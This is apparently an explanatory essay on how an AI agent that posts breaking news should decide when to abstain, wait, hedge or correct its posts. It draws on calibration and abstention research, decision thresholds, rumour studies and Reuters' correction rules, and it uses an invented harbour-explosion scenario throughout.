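One objection to training a model to abstain is that it will stop being useful. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a system that never answers can top a leaderboard that penalises errors, even though its score shows nothing about what it can do. The paper recommends reporting abstention rates beside accuracy, because two models with 85% accuracy are very different if one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%.

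Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI models shows how many more errors a model can make when it guesses instead of abstaining. On the short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and didn't answer 63.2%. Its caution led to 4.6 fewer correct answers per hundred questions, but 56 fewer wrong ones. Even so, more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, so it would have needed to abstain far more often before anyone could publish its answers unchecked.

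Newer models do much better. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, scores models from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions leave it unchanged. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

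Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, at 68%, but its net score is only 46. These figures imply that it answers about 22% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and error figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Of the answers each model gives, around 7% of Gemini's are wrong, compared with 24% of Claude's. Gemini gives about nine fewer correct answers per hundred questions, but its balance looks better for an account that posts unsupervised.

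A posting agent also loses less by abstaining than a chatbot does, because nobody is waiting for its answer and it can leave out a single claim, such as the cause of the harbour explosion, and still report the rest.

### When nobody knows yet

At 14:10 the agent doesn't know what caused the explosion, and its low confidence figure doesn't show whether another search would help. A search would help if the port authority has published the cause and the agent missed it, but not if the cause is still unknown because nobody has been able to examine the site.

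High confidence can be more dangerous than low confidence. By 14:40 the agent has three reports of a missile. If its developer has the model name the cause ten times, it may say "a missile" every time. The semantic entropy is then zero, the token probabilities are high, and the stated confidence may be well above 90%. These figures are accurate measures of what the documents say, but all three documents repeat one anonymous post. The ten answers agree because they all depend on that post, and if it is wrong, they are all wrong. Repeating the question varies the model's random choices but adds no evidence.

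Varying the evidence would be more informative. The software could remove every page that traces back to the anonymous post and ask again. If the answers no longer mention a missile, the agent's confidence depended entirely on that post. The developer can also ask the model separately who has been in a position to establish the cause and whether they have reported. At 14:40 nobody has, so the agent shouldn't state a cause, however well its documents agree. These two checks follow from how the methods work and would need testing before anyone relied on them.

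Models are fairly good at recognising questions that have long been open. In AbstentionBench, models generally did poorly except on questions with no known answer, and their scores on one set of those were nearly perfect. But a model's training text may describe such questions as unsolved, which it can't do for the cause of an explosion that happened a year after the text ended.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* calls for tests that include questions every model should decline to answer, such as the current time in a particular village when the model has no tools. The cause of the explosion is such a question, but only until investigators find it. To keep using it after that, a test-maker would have to save the pages available at 14:40 and mark "not yet known" as the correct answer based on those pages.

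### How fresh headlines affect judgement

Giving a model recent news can make its judgement worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The questions dated from January to July 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. Each model answered once without news and once with up to ten news extracts published before the question was created. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

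| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sport | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall accuracy fell from 64% to 62%, so the news did not help on average. With only 25 questions per subject, one question changes a model's score by four points, so the smaller differences may be chance.

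The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found some mistakes that would matter to a news agent. When asked without news whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model correctly answered no, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. It switched to yes when given headlines from late April and May saying that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%. Karkar and Chopra call this rumour overweighting. A model also correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, but changed its answer when given news of record highs, which they call recency bias.

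The study's calibration scores are harder to interpret. The scoring formula treats a model's confidence figure as the probability of "yes", but the prompt didn't specify this. A model that answered "no" with 90% confidence may therefore have been scored as if it had given "yes" a 90% chance. This could explain why GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitical questions without news but had a worse probability score than someone who always says 50%. The accuracy figures don't have this problem.

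Forecasting a tariff is different from reporting an explosion that has already happened, but an agent reporting the explosion will also read statements about what might happen, such as "officials fear a missile attack".

### "Likely" and "probably"

An agent that is 70% confident in a claim might call it "likely". Its developer can check that word by counting how many of the claims called "likely" proved true. The agent with the invented record of 1,000 drafts might use "likely" at 70% confidence and "almost certainly" at 90%. Readers would see a large difference between the two terms, although 67% of the "likely" claims and 75% of the "almost certainly" claims were true.

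The check doesn't show how readers understand "likely". If claims the agent labels "likely" prove true 70% of the time, it is using the word consistently, but a reader who takes it to mean 90% will still trust those posts too much. A percentage is more precise but can sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". A percentage can also suggest that somebody has measured the chance that a missile was involved, when the figure came from a model that had read three copies of the same rumour.

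In their Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues note that withholding doubtful answers may be better than showing them with a warning, particularly when users disregard such warnings. People who repeat a public post can also drop its qualifier, turning "It was probably a missile" into the accusation "It was a missile."

Training and testing can hide the risk in hedged answers. Beam's developers rewarded hedged answers as abstentions, and AbstentionBench also counts replies that express uncertainty as abstentions. That makes sense for a chatbot, whose user can ask a follow-up question. The post "probably a missile" still names a cause, so publishing software should require the same evidence for it as for any other claim about the cause. The agent could instead write "The port authority says investigators have not yet reached the site", which explains the uncertainty without making readers guess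 what "probably" means.

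## How sure should an agent be before it posts, and when should it wait?

How sure an agent should be depends on how much harm a false post would do compared with the good a correct one would do. Let a correct post be worth b, a wrong one cost c, and silence be worth 0. If a claim is true with probability p, posting it is worth on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c

The expected value of posting is above zero when p, the probability that the post is correct, is greater than c ÷ (b + c), where b is the good a correct post does and c is the harm a wrong one does. If c is nine times b, the threshold is 0.9.

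Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets follow the same rule, which Chow described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow's system abstains when the expected risk of answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. Only the ratio of b to c affects the decision. For a threshold of 0.85, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* awards 0.15 points for a correct answer and deducts 0.85 for a wrong one, but awarding 15 and deducting 85 would lead to the same decisions.

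At 14:40 the harbour agent's probability of a missile depends on how many of its reports are independent.

| Reports of a missile | Probability | Value of posting "A missile hit the harbour" |
|---|---|---|
| One, or three copies of one | 0.50 | −4.0 |
| Two independent | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| Three independent | 0.94 | 0.41 |

The agent should post if it has three independent reports, but not if it has three copies of the same report. If it mistakes the copies for independent reports, it will expect to gain 0.41 from a post that is actually worth −4. Two independent reports would satisfy many newsroom rules, but they are not enough with these gains and losses.

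### The value of waiting

An agent whose confidence is above the threshold may still do better to wait. If investigators will announce the cause in an hour, the agent can wait and post the right one. Waiting is then worth 1 − d, where d is the value lost by delaying. Posting now at 0.94 confidence is worth 0.41, so waiting is better if d is below about 0.59.

In general, waiting for the truth is better than posting now if d is less than (1 − p) × (b + c):

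| Probability | Value of posting now | Wait if the delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

By 14:05 the agent may be 99.9% sure that there was an explosion, and should post that at once. If it is only 94% sure of the claim about a missile, it should usually wait, because posting now is justified only if an hour's delay would reduce the value of a correct post by more than half.

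The statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential testing in the 1940s for evidence that arrives in pieces, as it usually does. The tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the pieces so far, accepts the claim if the product reaches an upper limit, rejects it if the product falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits for more evidence. If α is the acceptable chance of asserting a false claim and β the acceptable chance of rejecting a true one, the limits are roughly (1 − β) ÷ α and β ÷ (1 − α). With α at 1% and β at 5%, the agent would assert the missile claim when the product reached 95 and reject it when the product fell to about 0.05. Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of four, give a product of 64, so the agent would need a fourth like them.

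An agent with estimates of b, c and d can also work out whether to wait for the next piece of evidence. Suppose a news agency's reporter will reach the harbour in ten minutes. She has an 80% chance of reporting a missile if there was one, and a 20% chance if there wasn't. An agent that is 94% sure there was a missile could wait for her report and post only if she confirms it. Before subtracting the loss from delay, that plan is worth 0.65, compared with 0.41 for posting now, so waiting is better if the ten-minute delay loses less than about 0.24 in value. The calculation assumes that she finds things out for herself.

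Silverman argues in *Lies, Damn Lies and Viral Content*, a report on how news sites handle rumours, that checking a claim before passing it on often takes only minutes.

### How long rumours take to resolve

The median true rumour on Twitter took about two hours to resolve and the median false one about 14, according to Pheme's *On Twitter, it takes two hours to resolve a true rumor* (2016). Showing that something did not happen takes longer than showing that it did. Pheme, a research project on rumours in social media, followed rumours through nine news stories, including the 2014 siege in Sydney. The medians leave out rumours that nobody resolved, and 103 of the 330 rumour conversations the researchers analysed remained unverified.

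Later studies also found delays of many hours, although they measured different things. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) cites a study that found 10 to 20 hours between the start of a rumour and the sharing of fact checks. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that posts on X that received a helpful community note got their first after a median of 15.3 hours. The average was 65.7 hours because some notes came days later. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the note received a verdict, though nearly 88% of the notes never received one.

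The most recent figures come from *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which covers posts that people asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. When contributors wrote a note on such a post, the median note came only half an hour after the request to Grok. But X displays a note only if enough other contributors rate it helpful, and just 3.3% of the posts had a displayed note. X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, so an agent waiting for a note to support a true claim would never see one. The lack of a note is also weak evidence, because 84% of the posts had no note of any kind.

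These delays make waiting less valuable than it was in the example with the announcement. Waiting improves the result only when the claim is false, since a post repeating a true claim would have been correct anyway. Its value therefore depends on how quickly false rumours are exposed. If half are exposed within 14 hours, at a steady rate, then about 5% of those remaining are exposed each hour. The gain from an hour's wait at 0.94 then falls from 0.59 to about 0.03. An agent should therefore wait for a specific event, such as a press conference at 15:00, rather than in the hope that new evidence will appear.

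A claim also becomes less likely to be true the longer it stays unresolved, according to Pheme. The next table starts with a probability of 0.94 and assumes that claims resolve at steady rates, with a median of two hours for true claims and 14 hours for false ones.

| Hours without confirmation or denial | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.73 |
| 14 | 0.20 |

After two hours the unrounded figure is 0.898, just below the threshold. In reality it would fall more slowly for a missile, because investigators may need months to establish the cause of an explosion, whether or not it was a missile. But an agent shouldn't post in the evening based on a probability it calculated at 14:40.

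### What errors and delays cost

For some claims, staying silent does harm if the claim is true. If that harm is s, the threshold becomes c ÷ (b + c + s). The harm values in this table are invented, and b = 1 throughout.

| Claim | Cost if wrong (c) | Cost of silence if true (s) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person caused the explosion | 99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| A named person has died | 49 | 0 | 0.98 |
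| The port's operator is bankrupt | 19 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A missile hit the harbour | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The smoke may be toxic | 4 | 35 | 0.10 |

An innocent person who is named as a suspect may never recover. *The newsroom dilemma* (Pant and Trombetta, 2025) describes how, in April 2013, the New York Post put two people on its front page and hinted that they had bombed the Boston Marathon. Both were innocent, and one was 16. Waiting does little harm in such cases, because the police can pursue a suspect without the agent's help. It also does little harm when someone may have died, as in the Giffords case.

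False financial news can do damage before anyone corrects it. Pant and Trombetta mention a false 2008 Bloomberg report that United Airlines was filing for bankruptcy. The airline's shares fell by 75% before Bloomberg corrected it. Traders also lose money if true news reaches them late, so both c and d are high. But much of what one trader gains by hearing first is another trader's loss, so an account with a general audience has a reason to give speed less weight.

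A warning about smoke is different because people may breathe the smoke while the agent waits. With these numbers, the agent should warn them even if there is only a 10% chance that the smoke is toxic. A false alarm still does some harm, since people may ignore the next one. The agent also has to word the post as a warning, such as "The smoke may be toxic, and the fire service advises people nearby to stay indoors", because "The smoke is toxic" would be wrong nine times out of ten at those odds. The warning doesn't need to give a cause, so the agent can send it at 14:10 and wait to post about the missile.

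### Posts marked as unconfirmed

Attribution changes which claim has to pass the threshold. At 15:00 the agent may be only 60% sure that the explosion was a fuel accident but 99% sure that the government called it one. "The government says it was a fuel accident" therefore passes, although a reader who takes the government's statement as fact could still be misinformed.

The threshold for posting an unconfirmed rumour depends on how many readers notice the qualifier. Suppose "Unconfirmed reports blame a missile" has a benefit of 0.3 if there was a missile and a harm of 0.5 if there wasn't, because careful readers give it little weight. The threshold is then about 0.63. For readers who ignore "unconfirmed", the post has the same effect as a plain assertion, with a benefit of 1 if true and a harm of 9 if false. If a quarter of readers ignore it, the average benefit is about 0.48, the average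 harm is about 2.6 and the threshold rises to 0.85. If half do, the threshold is 0.88. At 14:40 the rumour has a probability of 0.5, so the agent shouldn't post it even if every reader notices the qualifier.

Experiments suggest that qualifiers have less effect than writers hope, especially in accusations. In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence* (2018), Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues taught 32 people in Germany to associate strangers' faces with short statements. Some statements were neutral, and others described bad behaviour, either as fact or with a qualifier such as "allegedly" or "people say". Participants liked the people in the negative statements much less afterwards, and the qualifier made no detectable difference. A second experiment had the same result. Another group rated the qualified statements as less trustworthy, but only by about one point on an 11-point scale, so a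 stronger warning might have had more effect. An agent that posts "X allegedly caused the explosion" should still expect to do X nearly as much harm as if it had left out "allegedly".

Brand, Scholl and Meyerhoff (2022), in *In Case of Doubt for the Speculation?*, gave people news headlines that explained events, with each explanation presented either as fact or as still under investigation. Both versions increased belief in the explanation equally. When participants later misremembered a headline, though, they more often recalled a fact as speculation than speculation as fact. Brand, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2023), in *When Linguistic Uncertainty Spreads Across Pieces of Information*, studied this problem for confirmed facts presented among speculation. Readers who see several unconfirmed posts may therefore later doubt the agent's accurate report of the fire.

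People can also remember a doubt without passing it on. *From Rumors to Facts, and Facts to Rumors* reports that consumers often share their beliefs without saying how sure they are. Management-Issues' *Heard it through the grapevine* describes one of the experiments, in which people passed along a rumour that a restaurant used worm meat in its burgers. The first people in the chain learned that the rumour was highly uncertain, but that doubt disappeared as others repeated it. An agent should therefore also estimate how a post will read after several people have repeated it.

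### Speed, accuracy and competitors

A news organisation that waits may lose the story to a rival, and economists disagree about how this affects accuracy. *Competition and Errors in Breaking News* (Shahanaghi, 2022) models firms that gain by being first and by being credible. In the model, firms sometimes publish without evidence because they can't commit in advance to holding back. This leads to errors even when a firm has no competitors, and competition leads to more.

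Pant and Trombetta find that competition can also make news outlets more careful. In their model, two outlets each have a tip that is probably right. Each can publish it immediately or pay to research the story, learn the truth and publish later. The first to publish gains a scoop value, v, which the two share if they publish together. Each outlet also wants readers to think it is capable of good research. Readers can see who published first, but not how much research each outlet did.

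Suppose readers expect no outlet to do research and give each a 50% chance of being capable. A lone outlet can't improve its reputation by researching, because readers will attribute a correct report to a good tip. If a rival publishes at once, an outlet that publishes later and gets the story right shows that it did the research, and its reputation rises from 0.5 to 1. But it gives up its half of the scoop, worth v ÷ 2, so research is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.5 − v ÷ 2. Once v reaches 1, no research that costs anything is worthwhile.

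The model therefore predicts that competition improves reporting on slow stories and worsens it on urgent ones, such as terrorist attacks. Better tips can also leave patient readers worse off, because readers give an outlet less credit for research when tips are usually right, so the outlet does less research. When the scoop value is high, giving a rumour to both outlets gets it published sooner than giving it to one. These are predictions from a model, not measurements, but they suggest that a network of agents competing to be first would help whoever started the missile rumour to get it published quickly.

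A developer can deal with Shahanaghi's commitment problem by building the threshold into the publishing software before anything happens. But the developer also chooses c, the loss assigned to a false post, and the threshold protects readers only if c includes their losses. The developer of an anonymous account that loses little by being wrong might set c at 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5, even if readers lose 9 from a false post.

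### When the numbers are wrong

Nobody can measure b, c or d for an event that has just begun, so the thresholds may look more precise than they are. But rough estimates are good enough unless the probability is close to the threshold. At a probability of 0.5, for example, the agent should stay silent about the missile for any c above 1. At 0.94, leaving aside the option of waiting, it should post for any c below 16. Writing the estimates down in advance also stops anyone from adjusting them to justify posting an exciting story.

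Errors in p are more dangerous. In the invented record of 1,000 drafts, only 75% of the claims with a stated confidence of 90% were true. Posting them would be worth an average of −1.5 each, although the agent would expect to break even. The software should therefore set p to the share of similar past claims that proved true, not to the model's stated confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a news agent, that could mean stricter thresholds for the kinds of claims on which it has most often been overconfident.

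Putting the threshold in the prompt is also unreliable. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. A line that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models also responded little to penalties stated in prompts, although training with penalties changed models' behaviour.

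Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to a corrected estimate of its confidence. This guarantees that raising the threshold never releases more answers. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than simply instructing the model to answer or abstain. A developer who corrects an agent's confidence using football results shouldn't expect the correction to work for reports of explosions.

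### The case against silence

When official sources don't answer in time, people fill the gap with rumours, according to *Digital media and misinformation*. A careful account that posts nothing leaves its followers to rely on less careful ones, so silence may do net harm. *How to deal with online rumours and debunking* reports that Silverman wants newsrooms to actively debunk false claims and find a middle ground between "mindlessly propagating" rumours and "silent restraint".

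This is a good reason to post something, but a poor one to assert that there was a missile. Readers who have already seen the claim gain little from seeing it again, and the agent's post will look to them like further confirmation.

Debunking the claim requires evidence too. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's study that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true, so an agent that dismissed whatever people doubted would deny many true reports. If a false denial is as bad as a false assertion, the agent should post "It wasn't a missile" only when the probability of a missile is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.9, it should neither assert nor deny that it was a missile.

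Even then, the agent can report the fire and say who is investigating. Whether it should mention the missile rumour depends partly on how far the rumour has spread. Silverman warns that even a mild association with a journalist can give a rumour "a layer of credibility". At 14:20, when only one anonymous account has blamed a missile, a post about the rumour would mostly help it spread. By 14:40, many readers will have seen it on a news site. If the agent has traced the reports, it can tell them, "Three news sites say a missile hit the harbour, but all three rely on one anonymous post."

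## How should an agent correct what it has already posted?

An agent that posts whenever it is at least 90% sure will sometimes be wrong, even if its confidence figures are accurate. It therefore needs rules for correcting its posts, and news agencies have detailed ones.

### Update, refile, correction or withdrawal

In its 2008 handbook, Reuters separated updates, which add new facts, from three kinds of notice for errors. The harbour examples are invented.

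| Notice | Used for | Harbour example |
|---|---|---|
| Update | New facts about a developing story | Firefighters have put out the fire |
| Refile | Trivial slips that don't affect the meaning | A typing error in "harbour" |
| Correction | Errors that change the meaning or damage the report's credibility | The explosion injured 12 people, not 21 |
| Withdrawal, or "kill" | Reports too flawed to correct | There was no explosion |

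An agent must never use an update to hide a mistake. If the number of people in hospital rises from 12 at 14:30 to 20 at 16:00, the agent should post the new figure as an update. If it wrote 21 because it misread 12, it has to publish a correction.

At Reuters, every correction starts with a line that gives the exact reason for it and includes the word "corrects" or "correcting". A corrected alert puts the wrong fact beside the right one, as in the handbook's example "5.4 MLN EUROS (NOT 4.5 MLN)". Reuters removes the wrong alert from clients' screens and shows the correction in its place. The next update doesn't replace a corrected story, so the correction stays visible.

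When an editor suspected an error but couldn't yet confirm it, Reuters sent clients a notice that it was checking the report. In the handbook's example, Reuters has reported that a president was badly hurt in a car crash, and then hears that he was not in the car. If the report proved wrong, Reuters withdrew it in a second notice, gave the reason and told clients whether to expect a replacement.

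Reuters' fact-checking unit submitted a newer version of these rules to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which covers automated alerts that report announcements nobody made. The team responsible can immediately publish a notice that the alert was an error, and an editing desk then withdraws the alert. The rules also have a separate label, "official", for corrections of a source's own mistake. If the port authority announces 21 injured and later admits that the number was 12, an agent that attributed the first figure reported it accurately. The agent still has to tell its readers about the change, and should make clear that the error was the port authority's.

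### The Johnston column

In July 2011 Reuters discovered that its withdrawal procedure worked badly on the web. The Baron's *Reuters changes kill rule after embarrassing error* (2011) reports that David Cay Johnston, a Pulitzer Prize-winning tax writer, wrongly claimed in his first column for Reuters that Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation had received billions in tax refunds. According to Poynter (2011), a reader suggested in a comment shortly after publication on 12 July that Johnston had misread the company's documents, and explained how a few hours later. Nobody at Reuters noticed the comments, partly because the website carried two versions of the column.

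Johnston learned of the problem from a comment on a tax blog in the middle of the following night, and at first defended his figures. By the time Reuters withdrew the column, it had been online for more than a day and NPR had interviewed him about it. Reuters posted a notice of the withdrawal but left the column unmarked for another couple of hours. It then deleted the column, so people who followed old links found an error page. That evening Reuters published a second column in which Johnston explained his mistake.

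James Ledbetter, Reuters' opinion editor, told Poynter that for most of the agency's history "there was nothing to take down". A wire service could send its clients a notice, but it had no public page to correct. Under the new practice, Reuters would put a notice at the top of a wrong column, strike through the incorrect part and leave the page online. Ledbetter thought deleting the column would be less transparent and could be abused.

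Annotation is better for readers who arrive late, because an old link takes them to an explanation. It also preserves readers' comments, which in this case had identified the error within hours. Reuters made an exception for automatically generated copies of columns, which its staff couldn't edit and so would delete. An agent may have the same problem on a platform that doesn't allow editing. If it has to delete a post, it should publish a notice that identifies the post and explains what was wrong.

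### Do corrections change what people believe?

Corrections help but rarely undo all the damage. False information can continue to affect people's memory and reasoning after a retraction, which *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) calls the continued influence effect. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small remaining effect on average (a correlation of −0.05, where 0 would mean none). Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and less well when people had seen the false claim several times or believed its source was credible.

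An influential meta-analysis found that corrections on scientific subjects had an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined two different effects. The first is how much a correction helps, measured by comparing people who saw it with people who saw only the false claim. The second is how much damage remains, measured by comparing corrected people with people who never saw the claim.

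Chan and Albarracin (2025), who did the meta-analysis, replied that they had combined the effects on purpose, to weigh the benefit of corrections against the misinformation's remaining influence. They estimated the benefit alone at 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), so both sides accept that corrections help. A combined effect near zero suggests that a correction removes about half of the misinformation's influence, although most of the experiments measured either the influence removed or the influence remaining, not both. Even 0.39 may be too high, because the pattern of results suggests that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections failed.

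The evidence is less clear for accusations against a person. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) combined three experiments and found no conclusive evidence that people still liked someone less after misinformation about them was retracted. The estimated effect was −0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.09, so moderate lasting harm remains possible. An agent shouldn't rely on a retraction to repair the reputation of someone it has wrongly accused.

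People also forget corrections. In two experiments with nearly 7,000 participants, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that fact-checks changed people's beliefs immediately but that the effect faded. Most of the improvement disappeared within two weeks, according to a summary by the research group, Yonsei Comm SSK (2026). Reminders made the effect last longer. An agent should therefore mention the correction again when it next writes about the harbour.

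Psychologists once worried that repeating a false claim in a correction would make people believe it more. But *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) notes that later studies failed to reproduce this effect, and its title reports the opposite. The correction can therefore mention the missile, but it shouldn't just repost the original with a comment. Vraga and Bode (2025), in *Correcting What's True*, found that people take sharing a story as an endorsement, and they advise against sharing misinformation to debunk it.

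### Reaching the people who saw the error

In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues tested what happens when a news outlet retracts its own report. They showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS, and then showed them a second feed. Without a correction, 63.3% considered the claim accurate, compared with 53.2% of those who saw an outsider question the report and 19.0% of those who saw the CBC retract it.

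The gap may have come partly from the wording, because the outlet admitted in its retraction that the reporting was unreliable, while the outsider only questioned the source. The experiment also covered just one story, from an outlet that most participants didn't know well. Every participant in the retraction group had the retraction in their feed, which doesn't happen on a real social network.

The next table applies the study's percentages to 10,000 readers of a false post to show how much the reach of a correction matters.

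| Share of those readers who see the retraction | Readers who still believe the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 6,330 |
| 30% | 5,001 |
| 60% | 3,672 |
| All | 1,900 |

A retraction that reaches 30% of readers leaves more than two and a half times as many people believing the original claim as one that reaches everyone. False claims may also spread further than corrections. The automated fact-checking site Lenz cites a 2018 study in *Science*, which found that people on Twitter were 70% more likely to share false stories than true ones. The study didn't test corrections, but a dull correction to an exciting story seems unlikely to spread more than true stories did.

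People are more likely to see a correction if the agent publishes it as a new post, which appears in followers' feeds, and also replies beneath the original, where later visitors will find it. The agent can also notify accounts that shared the original. If it publishes on several platforms, it has to correct every copy. It is easy to miss one, as Reuters found with the two versions of Johnston's column.

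An outlet loses some trust when it admits an error. In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, the retraction reduced trust in the CBC by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. The standardised loss (0.12) was far smaller than the standardised gain in accurate belief (0.91). Trust also fell by 0.06 points when only the outsider questioned the report. Dan Gillmor, one of the researchers, warned in Nieman Lab (2023) that keeping quiet is counterproductive because somebody else is bound to notice. But both losses were measured against participants who saw nothing more about the story, so an operator has something to gain by hiding a mistake that nobody else notices.

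People might judge an AI account differently from a broadcaster. PulseAugur's *Social chatbots should self-correct errors to maintain user trust, study finds* reports that chatbots kept more credibility when they corrected themselves than when an outside source corrected them. The article is weak evidence about public posts because it is an AI-generated summary and concerns conversations.

### A record of every claim

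An agent can't correct a claim that it has no record of making. Its publishing software should therefore store each claim separately. At 14:45, when the agent wrongly posts that a missile has hit the harbour, the record might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A missile hit the harbour |
| Form | Stated as fact, without attribution |
| Posted | 14:45, with links to every copy |
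| Evidence | Three news reports, saved as they appeared at 14:40 |
| Origin of the evidence | One anonymous post from 14:20 |
| Later posts that depend on it | None yet |
| Next check | 15:00 |
| Status | Current |

The agent needs the saved pages because the news sites may edit or delete their reports. It needs the list of dependent posts because it may repeat an error in later posts. If it writes at 14:55 that insurers are assessing "the missile attack", that post will also need correcting.

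The software should prompt the agent to recheck its posts on a schedule, every few minutes at first and less often as the story settles. It should also trigger a check when a source changes its report, an official body makes a statement or readers dispute the post, and before the agent writes about the event again. At 15:00, the government's statement about a fuel accident would be enough to trigger a check.

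A model's own doubts do not reliably lead it to correct its posts. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models sometimes retract wrong answers but usually do not, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the error. The study left out reasoning models, which retract far more often. Instructing a model to fix mistakes is also unreliable. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models that had the relevant knowledge still followed false information in the prompt 31% of the time after researchers told them to correct it.

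An agent can also change its records too readily. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) separates reliable corrections, which may justify changing a memory, from rumours and the assistant's own false statements, which do not. If the agent had correctly posted that fuel caused the explosion, it should check a new rumour about a missile but not correct the post immediately.

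### Do agents notice that a memory is out of date?

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when new information invalidates an old memory without directly contradicting it. Suppose a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes, although the user never cancelled them. The test has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions for each.

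Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 55.2%. The table separates scenarios where the remembered fact itself changed from those where a related fact changed, as in the broken leg example.

| What the model had to do | The fact itself changed | A related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the outdated memory when asked about it | 92% | 69% |
| Reject a request that assumed the old fact | 30% | 14% |
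| Act on the new fact without a hint | 71% | 55% |

GPT-5.4 averaged only 15.7%. The low scores for rejecting outdated assumptions are the most worrying for a news agent. An agent might correctly answer a software check that no missile hit the harbour, but then assume that one did when a reader asks how many people it killed.

Separate memory systems didn't solve the problem. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems tested, often retrieved the old memory when new evidence arrived, but identified it as needing an update in only 3.3% of those cases. Chao and colleagues then built CUPMEM, which checks whether old memories are still valid as soon as new information comes in. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it acted on new facts without a hint in only 32% to 43% of cases. These tests used personal conversations, not news, but a news agent also has to work out which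 of its old claims a new report affects.

Storing the new fact beside the old one can also cause errors. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses a memory built from 892 facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. In the test set, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting the top results by date usually put the current version first, but the old one remained among the results. When no dates were shown, models reading the results of two systems that always returned the same top result differed in accuracy between the systems by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points, because the other results were different.

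An agent still needs the old claim to explain its correction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep old memories but mark them as superseded, and trace which later claims relied on them. A superseded memory can still be used for questions about the past but ranks lower for questions about the present. In a test with 300 questions, removing the tracing step increased the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the links between memories, whereas a real agent would have to record them itself. The publishing software could do this by filling in the list of dependent posts whenever the agent writes about the harbour.

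### When the agent finds its own post

At 16:00 the agent searches for news about the harbour and finds its own post from 14:45, along with two sites that repeated it. None of them is new evidence. Suppose the agent had correctly put the probability of a missile at 0.50, but now mistakenly treats all three as independent reports, each four times as likely if there was a missile as if there was not. Its odds rise from even to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

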